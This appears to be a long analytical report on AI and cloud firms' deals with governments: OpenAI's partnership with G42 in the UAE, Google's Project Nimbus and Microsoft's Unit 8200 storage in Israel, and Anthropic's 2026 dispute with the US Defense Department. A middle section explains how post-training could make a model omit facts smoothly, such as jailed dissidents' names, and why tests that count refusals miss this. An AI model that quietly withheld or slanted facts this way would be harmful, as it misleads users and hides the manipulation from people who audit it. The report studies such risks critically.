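OpenAI and G42 have been partners since October 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. Six years after OpenAI's leaders had discussed making governments compete to fund it, Altman was regularly visiting the UAE to raise money. In October 2025 MGX, which also owns part of Anthropic, bought OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Albergotti (2026) in Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. MGX bought the shares from existing shareholders, so the money didn't go to OpenAI. But by February 2026 Altman was looking for another $50 billion, and Abu Dhabi was an obvious place to ask. Amodei had warned his staff about the soft power of a possible future investor.

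The data center project is much larger. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced an AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. It was to be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI said it would join G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes this as the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for helping governments build "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country can run at home and adapt to its needs. In return for access to American chips, which need US export licenses, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers and to cut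 its AI ties with China.

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be next. Officials have since revised the plan and now expect to spread most of the campus across several sites, some of them underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The campus will evidently serve the military as well as schools and banks, but nobody has reported that the military will use OpenAI's models. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

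OpenAI's target for the first 200 megawatts was 2026. On December 8, with about three weeks left, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings for this capacity were complete. The site was then entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

OpenAI began running models in the UAE before the campus was ready. Organizations there have been able to store their ChatGPT data in the country since November 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI began offering business and university customers the option of having their prompts and files processed on chips there too. The only other places with this option were the United States and Europe, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. At launch it covered only GPT-5.2, and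 functions such as logging in could still run elsewhere.

Local processing reassures a bank or a ministry that no foreign government can easily get at its data. It is less reassuring for a student in Abu Dhabi who asks about a banned subject, because the government most likely to care is the local one, whose police can easily reach the student.

To run a model on Emirati chips, OpenAI also has to load the model's weights onto those chips, where someone could steal the weights. In a paper on the security of OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval, and that it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. It also acknowledged that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI keeps these promises.

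On November 2, 2026, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a story from the Emirati state news agency, listed them:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- Mubadala will use them to analyze investments and assess risk.
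- Abu Dhabi's government will use them to check applications for permits and certificates against its regulations.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years helping to bring them to government, businesses and schools across the UAE.

The permit system was already in use for food imports. According to a government statement summarized in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. Faster decisions on food shipments seem unlikely to contribute to oppression. The agreement with Inception42 is more open-ended, since it covers schools and any part of government that signs up.

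### What Semafor reported about a government version

On February 6, 2026, Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. Ordinary users would keep the global version.

OpenAI officials themselves told Semafor that the government would use the adapted version. The claim about the monarchy's political line has weaker support. It comes from one anonymous person who had worked on the project, and it describes what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI and the UAE were still working out details, and the finished version "may come with content restrictions". No internal document has become public, so outsiders can't check whether the political line was a written requirement or something an Emirati official said in a meeting.

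OpenAI doesn't appear to have released this version. The November announcement described several government uses of OpenAI's models but no ChatGPT adapted to Emirati politics. The projects could still be related. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that, according to a senior Abu Dhabi official, the emirate's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, about when Semafor published. But Semafor described a tool for the national government, and the permit system belongs to the emirate. OpenAI may have dropped the tool, delayed it or delivered it quietly.

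### How post-training changes the answers

A language model is trained in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This gives it most of its knowledge, but the computing is very expensive. In post-training, the developer shows it a much smaller number of example answers, or grades the answers it produces, and adjusts its weights so that it gives the preferred kind more often. Albergotti reported that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country in post-training because repeating pre-training would cost too much.

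A small adjustment can change a great deal. Suppose ChatGPT names jailed dissidents in 90% of its answers to some question and stays vague in the other 10%, so the odds of naming them are 9 to 1. One common method rewards the preferred answers and penalizes the model for straying from its original behavior. If *r* is the extra reward for a vague answer and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

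new odds = old odds × e^(−*r*/*β*).

When *r* is four times *β*, the odds that the model names the dissidents fall by a factor of about 55, from 9 to 1 in favor to about 6 to 1 against. It then names them in 14% of its answers.

The training can leave the facts in the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes an experiment on openly downloadable models, mostly Chinese. Frank found the pattern of internal activity that separated politically sensitive questions from harmless ones, then blocked it. Three of the four models he altered then gave accurate answers, so they still contained the facts. The fourth often substituted the wrong historical events.

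A company could instead give the model hidden instructions or put a separate filter in front of it. Filters tend to produce an obvious refusal or error message, while post-training can produce a smooth, confident answer that leaves something out, and a reader is much less likely to notice the omission.

### Which promises apply to which products

OpenAI published its approach to localization, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the day of Semafor's report. The document names one pilot, a ChatGPT for students in Estonia, and mentions unnamed "other countries". It doesn't name the UAE.

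Some of OpenAI's promises, which it calls its red lines, cover every deployment of its models, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting people's privacy.

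Other promises apply only when OpenAI offers a product directly to consumers, as it does with ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

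These promises come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that localization should never override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance", an exception that is less plain in the February statement. It also encouraged outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer promises, "though we do not require it".

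If somebody asks whether the UAE holds political prisoners, a good answer would mention people such as Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist arrested in 2017 and sentenced to ten years in prison. It would also say that the government regards such cases as ordinary crimes.

| Promise | Global ChatGPT in the UAE | Government version | Another firm's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Applies | Applies | Applies |
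| Localization can't change the substance or balance of facts | Applies, except for legal compliance | Not required | Not required |
| A notice wherever the law removes content | Applies | Not required | Not required |

Residents have the most protection when they use the global ChatGPT. OpenAI could not train it to say that the UAE has no political prisoners just because the government wanted it to. OpenAI could remove Mansoor's name from an answer if Emirati law required it, but ChatGPT would have to disclose that something was missing. This exception could be large, because Emirati law makes it a crime to damage the state's reputation online, and the rulers who wrote that law benefit from it. Readers would still learn quite a lot from a notice that the law forbids part of the answer.

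Suppose a ministry employee asks the government version the same question, and it replies that the courts have convicted some terrorists and that the country has no political prisoners. This would not break OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, which covers only consumer products. A critic could say the answer is manipulation and violates the red lines. But OpenAI could reply that the red lines ban "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and that one official reading his own government's position is neither. That reply would be weaker if the ministry used the tool to write textbooks or answer the public. If the ministry asked the model to find people who had posted in support of Mansoor, it would be using the model for persecution, which the red lines forbid everywhere.

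The third route runs through another company, for example one that sells Emirati schools a history tutor built on OpenAI's models. The developer could instruct the tutor to avoid domestic politics, and if a pupil asked about prisoners, it might politely change the subject without disclosing the restriction. OpenAI's usage policies would still bind the developer. OpenAI points out that users can always go to ChatGPT itself for a transparent experience, but a pupil would first have to suspect that the tutor had left something out.

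So OpenAI could probably have built what the UAE reportedly hoped for without breaking the promises it published that day. OpenAI may have had good reasons to limit those promises. A bank's chatbot shouldn't have to discuss politics, and a government can reasonably want a drafting tool that knows its official positions. But the same exemption also covers a state that wants a chatbot to repeat its political line.

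### Whether tests could catch a breach

Researchers have mostly measured political censorship in language models by comparing Chinese models with American ones. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, found that the Chinese models refused to answer much more often. They put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models, and the Chinese ones refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

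A count of refusals would miss the kind of answer that post-training can produce. In one family of models, Frank found that refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers moved as far as his scale allowed toward the Chinese government's account of events. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded this as the end of censorship. (An AI model scored the answers, and such judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters, so the size of the shift is uncertain.)

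In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) did look for silent omissions. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and collected 156,486 answers. They counted an omission as "soft censorship" if at least 80% of the models mentioned what was left out, such as a crime the person was accused of. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out. The method fits OpenAI's promise about facts fairly well, but it depends on the models agreeing on what belongs in an answer, and for people born in China they agreed in only 9 of 57 cases. Models that gave shorter answers also tended to omit more, whether or not anyone had censored them.

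*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with political requests that differed only in the country where they were set. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China than one set in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to criticize, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain why changing the country's name changed how the models responded.

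Some bias of this kind arises without a deal or a deliberate choice. A *Nature* study found Chinese state-coordinated media in a public training dataset, and several OpenAI and Anthropic models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that media 3% to nearly 10% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). American models also treat rulers unequally. In a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticizing President Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticizing Saudi Arabia's crown prince, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The results for China vary by model. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving 50 true claims critical of China, compared with 70% for harmless political claims.

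A test of OpenAI's promise would therefore have to separate what the company changed for the UAE from what ChatGPT does everywhere. Testers could ask about political prisoners in the UAE and in Belarus, from accounts in Abu Dhabi and in Paris, and count the answers that name real prisoners. With invented results:

| Question about | Account in Abu Dhabi | Account in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE | 60% | 90% |
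| Belarus | 85% | 88% |

The Abu Dhabi account does worse by 30 points on the UAE and by 3 points on Belarus. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 27 points that a general difference between the accounts can't explain. The testers would then check the incomplete answers for the promised notice. OpenAI would be keeping its word if the notice was there, and most likely breaking it if not. The test would need plenty of questions, since Frank found that apparently widespread censorship in a trial with 8 prompts per condition mostly disappeared when he used 32.

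Anyone with accounts in both places could run this test on the global ChatGPT, but people outside the government would need a login to run it on the government version. The public would probably need a leak or a whistleblower to learn how that version answers questions about prisoners. Even a biased answer there wouldn't break the promise about facts.

### The case for selling to the UAE

OpenAI argues that countries will adopt somebody's AI, and that they would do better to adopt America's. It wrote that it could support countries that would rather "build on democratic AI rails" and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions of AI, whose makers would use them "to consolidate power".

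This argument has some merit. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and its residents can use a global version of ChatGPT that comes with promises no Chinese developer is likely to make. Albergotti also argued that governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because people can get around restrictions or run open models on their own devices.

OpenAI uses "democratic" to describe where the AI comes from, but the buyer in Abu Dhabi is a hereditary government whose national security adviser chairs OpenAI's local partner. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, had already questioned the argument that the Gulf states would otherwise turn to China. The Decoder argued that AI-written text reaches every part of society, so even small changes to its narratives in the government version can have lasting effects.

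The comparison with China is also weakest on the subject Emirati rulers care about most. Chinese models are evasive mainly about China. If Liu and colleagues' results hold for the Gulf, a Chinese model would answer a question about Emirati prisoners more readily than one about Chinese prisoners, and might well be franker than an American model adapted to the monarchy's views.

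## Google's and Microsoft's contracts with Israel

OpenAI limited its promise about facts to consumer products, so the promise didn't cover a version of ChatGPT made for a government. Google and Microsoft promised more broadly that their standard rules bound their cloud customers. Both sold cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its Defense Ministry. Contract documents and leaked reports suggest that Google accepted terms that override many of its rules. Microsoft sold to the ministry on its ordinary terms, and in September 2025 it relied on them to cut off some services to an intelligence unit.

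Israel is not an authoritarian government in the sense used here, but Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in its elections. They have no more say over whether the Israeli military records their phone calls than Saudis have over their own police.

### What Google expected from Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract that Israel awarded jointly to Google and Amazon in 2021. Under it, Israeli ministries store data and run software in the companies' data centers instead of their own, and they can use the companies' AI tools. The customers include the Defense Ministry and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service.

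Google hoped to earn much more than its share of the $1.2 billion. In January 2021 its staff estimated that a data center in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, because banks and private companies would use it too. The estimate comes from a confidential assessment described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

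The company also knew it would have little say over the terms. A month earlier one of its lawyers, Edward du Boulay, had told executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel could change the contract on its own and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. His email appeared in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

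### Whose rules apply to Nimbus

In 2024 a Google spokesperson said that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". That October, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave employees the same assurance when one asked how Nimbus fitted the company's AI Principles. Google's standard cloud terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm.

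The Israeli government had described the arrangement differently in a 63-page overview of the contract. It wrote that it had adjusted the suppliers' service agreements and that the "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". Israel had posted the overview on its public procurement website, but the Finance Ministry says the adjusted terms themselves are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with Google's.

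Both accounts could be partly true. The Intercept reported that Israel agreed to follow Google's acceptable use policy, which supports half of the spokesperson's statement. But the policy doesn't seem to protect Palestinians much. Google's staff thought Israel was unlikely to break it because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself", so they were apparently thinking of things like viruses and sexual images. They also noted that if Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the reading most favorable to the customer would apply.

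Google's staff understood the contract to let government customers use the company's services "for any reason except violation of applicable law to the Customer", which is close to an "any lawful use" term. The Israeli army, one of those customers, governs Palestinians in the West Bank largely through its own military orders, so it writes much of the law that is supposed to restrain it.

Google has also said repeatedly that Nimbus is not "directed at" classified or very sensitive work, or at military work connected with weapons or intelligence. The leaked reports partly support this. Nimbus was meant for unclassified work, and Israel planned a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, for classified work. Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its role in Natrolite. But unclassified data is enough for the Shin Bet to do a great deal to someone. And "directed at" describes what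 Google thinks the contract is for, while according to the Israeli overview, the government can "make any use of any service" in Google's catalog.

### What Google knew before it signed

Four months before Google's deal with Israel, the company's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that its cloud services could contribute to "human rights violations", including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted. They expected Google to have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software.

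One consultant, Business for Social Responsibility, recommended that Google withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google probably could not have followed this advice, because the contract did not allow it to restrict which services the government used. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Google's full set of AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the Defense Ministry. Google's staff had also recommended asking Israel for extra assurances, but it is not publicly known whether the company did.

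Facebook's staff had also listed the dangers of entering China, but Facebook never launched there. Google went ahead with its bid for the Israeli contract, which Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business, was to approve personally with the risks listed for him.

In Google's defense, much of Nimbus is probably routine government work, such as storing tax records. Refusing the whole contract would have affected Israeli civil servants far more than soldiers. The consultant's advice to sell to the ministries but keep AI from the military was therefore a sensible compromise. Google took the contract even though Israel's terms ruled that compromise out.

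Google says it follows the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard that calls for human-rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and reporting harm that a company's business may do to people's rights. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that signing a contract that prevents such checks "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". He also thought Google could face lawsuits if it knew, or should have known, that the military might use its software to commit serious abuses. But the outcome of such a lawsuit would be uncertain, because courts have almost never ruled on whether supplying software can make a company complicit in a war crime.

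Google's executives may not know what Nimbus is used for, even when they describe its uses, but a few of the company's employees may know much more. The contract required a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with Google. They would also train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills.

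### The ban on suspension and the coded payments

In October 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of the contract. They drew on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations, according to +972's article as republished by The Wire. They reported that Google and Amazon had accepted two unusual demands.

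Under the first, the companies may not suspend Israel's access, even if Israel violates their terms of use. Other sources give this claim good support. Soon after Google won the contract, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether a company could end the service. He answered, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Google's staff had also noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

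The second demand was for a secret signal. A court in the United States or Europe can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* explained how the companies would reportedly get around such an order. They would pay the Israeli government an amount in shekels based on the dialing code of the country that asked, with zeros added to make four digits. A request from Ireland (353) would mean a payment of 3,530 shekels, and one from Italy (39) would mean 3,900. If the company could not legally reveal the country even this way, it would pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours so that Israel would at least know someone had its data.

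Lawyers consulted by The Guardian thought the signal would evade American and European law. Google's staff had seen the same danger, writing that the contract would require Google to consult Israel before answering foreign investigators, and sometimes get its approval, which "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law". This makes a duty to warn Israel quite believable, but it doesn't confirm the coded payments, for which the evidence is the Finance Ministry documents. Even an authentic contract would prove only that the companies agreed to send the signal, which they may never have needed to do.

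Amazon said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations", and Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations in any country. Israel's Finance Ministry said the claim that its suppliers break the law was baseless, but declined to discuss the contract terms because they are confidential. Amazon's answer comes close to denying that the system operates, but Amazon could have no such process today and still have signed a clause that requires one.

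The ban on suspension is easier to defend than the signal. A government that moves its records to a foreign company's cloud has good reason to worry that the company might cut off its service during a war, perhaps under pressure from activists or another government. Israel could have addressed that worry by requiring long notice or an arbitrator's ruling before any suspension, but it reportedly got a ban that applies no matter how it uses the service.

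### A support request about drone footage

In August 2025 a former Google employee made a much more specific accusation in a complaint to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The following February, the Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described the complaint and internal documents attached to it.

In July 2024 someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's cloud support staff for help with Gemini, the company's AI model. The customer wanted Gemini to identify objects such as drones, armored vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video, and described a bug that sometimes made the analysis fail. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. CloudEx sponsored a conference called "IT for IDF" (Israel Defense Forces) in 2024, and the whistleblower says the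 company works for the military.

Google's support staff made suggestions and ran their own tests. After several messages, the customer said the problem had resolved itself. Another Google employee, who according to the complaint worked on the military's account, had received a copy of the first request.

At the time, Google's AI Principles still ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google had adopted the principles after employees protested its work on Project Maven, which also involved analyzing drone footage. The whistleblower argues that Google misled investors by breaking a policy it had cited in its federal filings. In a statement to the Post, the whistleblower called Google's ethics reviews "robust" on other projects, but said that "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true".

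Google replied that it had answered a general question with "standard, help desk information". It said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

Google's price list gives an idea of what that money could buy. The Post found that Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. If the customer had used that service and spent $200 in a month, the total would have been

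1,000 + 200 / 0.15 ≈ 2,333 minutes, or about 39 hours of footage.

One drone camera running day and night records about 720 hours a month, so 39 hours would cover roughly 5% of its footage. Google is probably right that nobody was running a large surveillance program from this account. But 39 hours is plenty for finding out whether the software can recognize a soldier from the air, which is what a contractor would want to know before building something bigger. (The request concerned Gemini, which may have cost a different amount.)

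Google's principles also didn't exempt small customers. They depended mostly on what the technology was for, and the evidence against Google is thinner on that point. Software that spots soldiers and vehicles could help aim a missile or warn a base of an attack. The whistleblower says the work was connected with military operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. Based on what is public, Google's staff helped a likely military user with a task they should have asked about under the company's principles, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that anyone asked.

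In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that Google employees had rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. One employee warned that if Google refused the Defense Ministry's requests, Israel might turn to Amazon.

The SEC declined to comment on the complaint. It doesn't publish complaints, and filing one doesn't oblige it to investigate.

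### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Microsoft lost the competition for Nimbus but kept selling to the Defense Ministry. One user was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the military. Israel controls the Palestinian telecommunications network and can record huge numbers of calls, and the recordings no longer fit on the military's own servers, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the next year the unit began using a storage system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

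The Guardian, +972 and Local Call revealed the system on August 6, 2025. The best-known figure, "a million calls an hour", appears in the headline of Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). Ara describes it as the project's motto and goal, so it may not be a measurement. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) puts the volume at millions of calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200.

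Unit 8200 recorded people's calls indiscriminately and kept the recordings, so an officer who became interested in someone could listen to calls from before that person was under suspicion. Sources told the reporters that the unit used the archive to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. They also said that the military used it to find material for blackmailing or detaining people, and to justify killings afterwards.

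AI matters more here than it did in Geedge's firewalls because nobody could listen to that many calls. The military reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate the recordings, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. One of them, Lavender, scored people in Gaza from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and reportedly used intercepted calls as one factor. A mistranslated sentence could raise someone's score. The military says such systems only assist its analysts. Microsoft says it did not make or supply software of this kind, and that nobody told Nadella what data Unit 8200 planned to store.

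### Why the second review found what the first did not

Microsoft had already investigated once, after employee protests and earlier press reports. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

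After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

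Microsoft reached this conclusion using only its own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. Many of those records must have existed in May, when the first review found nothing. That review was mostly about whether the military used Azure to hurt people, which billing records can't show. The Guardian then told Microsoft which unit to look at, what the unit was storing and in which country. A company's claim of "no evidence" may therefore mean very little when the company doesn't know what to look for and won't look at the data.

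Microsoft has a decent reason for not reading its customers' files. Hospitals and banks would stop using its cloud if its staff could do so whenever someone made an accusation. But this means its ban on mass surveillance depends on leaks. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not get. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, criticized Microsoft for needing a public leak before it felt compelled to look.

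An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek reported that the review had found that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith didn't go that far. He also didn't say that Unit 8200 had broken Microsoft's terms, although it is difficult to explain the cut-off any other way. Neither review has established whether the recordings helped to choose bombing targets. To find out, Microsoft would have had to read the files or question the people who used them.

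The cut-off probably didn't end the surveillance. Sources told The Guardian, in a report cited by GeekWire, that Unit 8200 moved the data in early August, soon after the story appeared, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks later. Amazon didn't respond to The Guardian's request for comment.

### What Microsoft changed and what it still supplies

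Microsoft left most of its business with the ministry in place. The company wrote in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, that it still provided software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services including translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups had asked it to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses, whichever Israeli agency was the customer.

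Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the office's work with Israel's Defense Ministry, and Microsoft put the office under its French branch, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder, citing Globes, reported that the investigators had asked whether the Israeli office was open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. People familiar with the inquiry said it had also examined employees' conflicting loyalties to the company and the military. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit, and some were still reservists, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

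Most Jewish Israelis are drafted, so it would be unfair to treat military service as proof of disloyalty. But an employee with an Israeli security clearance may know things that Israeli law forbids them to tell a manager in Seattle. Google's contract creates the same problem by design, through its Classified Team.

Microsoft's summary doesn't mention the departures. The company promises to look more closely at security clearances outside the United States, to review national-security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to reconsider its policies when political conditions change. It also set up a channel through which employees can report misuse anonymously. This channel may be the most useful change, because Microsoft can't see the data and will usually need somebody to report misuse. The summary gives no timetable for most of the changes and no way for outsiders to check them.

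Shareholder proposals have had little effect so far. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders voted down a proposal for the company to assess whether its human-rights due diligence works. In a new proposal, IPJC (2026), an American peace and justice center, called the process ineffective and listed harms to the company, including a boycott and opposition from staff.

A complaint filed with the Dutch data protection authority on December 7, 2026, is based on documents from another whistleblower. It concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to ask Israel for permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. Two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, say internal Microsoft technical logs show that the company's Dutch servers handle the app's security, monitoring and login functions. Amnesty International's Security Lab independently reviewed the records, according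 to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

If the logs are accurate, Microsoft's cut-off didn't cover a system that many Palestinians have to use. But running an app's login page is very different from storing intercepted calls, and the regulator would have to decide whether Microsoft is breaking any law. European privacy law can protect people whose data a company processes in the Netherlands, even if they have never been there. It also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual worldwide revenue for some violations, as i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) noted.

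### Why Microsoft could withdraw services

Microsoft's contract made it fairly easy to act, mainly because the company had never agreed to Israel's special terms.

| | Microsoft and the Defense Ministry | Google and Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Microsoft's standard terms | Terms adjusted by Israel, confidential |
| Can the company suspend service for misuse? | Yes, and it did in 2025 | Reportedly not |
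| Where the data sits | Partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | Data centers in Israel |
| Leaving the contract | Up for renewal at the end of 2026 | Israel can extend it to as long as 23 years |

Globes called it negligent of Israel to store the data in the Netherlands, and from the ministry's point of view it was, because the location exposed Microsoft to European regulators and gave it another reason to act. Nimbus data is mostly stored in Israel, under Israeli jurisdiction, and a company that withdraws from the contract on its own faces heavy penalties.

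In May 2026 EFF argued that Microsoft's example proved that Google and Amazon could act too. That is only partly right, because Microsoft was enforcing its contract, using a right that Google and Amazon reportedly gave up. Google could still try to renegotiate, or it could break its contract by ending AI sales to the military and accept the penalties.

Google says its standard terms govern Nimbus. If so, it should be able to suspend a customer that breaks them, and it should explain what it has done to check for violations. If it can't suspend Israel, its assurances to employees and the public were misleading. Google could clear this up by publishing the adjusted terms, but it would probably need Israel's permission. EFF says Google has repeatedly promised to answer its questions about Nimbus, but that it has seen no meaningful action after more than a year and a half.

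In response to the dispute, Israel's defense agencies have moved large parts of their cloud systems from Microsoft to Google and Amazon. The Decoder, again citing Globes, reported that the ministry wants to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale, mostly for desktop software. Microsoft, which enforced its rules against one unit, stands to lose much of the ministry's cloud business to Google and Amazon, which reportedly promised never to take such action.

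## The 2026 dispute over military use of AI in the United States

Microsoft lost business in Israel after it enforced its rules against one military unit. Anthropic's rules led to a more serious dispute with the US government. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, but Anthropic would not let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google signed their own agreements with the department.

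AI companies usually describe the surveillance of whole populations as something authoritarian governments do. The dispute tested whether a company would hold its own elected government to the same limit, and what would happen if it did. V-Dem and Freedom House both still class the United States as a democracy. Others, including the Polity Project and The Intercept, disagree. The Intercept, which obtained many of the contracts, tells readers in a fundraising appeal that Donald Trump is carrying out "a full-on authoritarian takeover". The administration says it is defending democratic control. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that the president and "the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

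### What Anthropic refused

The fullest account of the negotiations is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after reviewing evidence from both sides. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the department. That fall, officials asked it to remove every restriction on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

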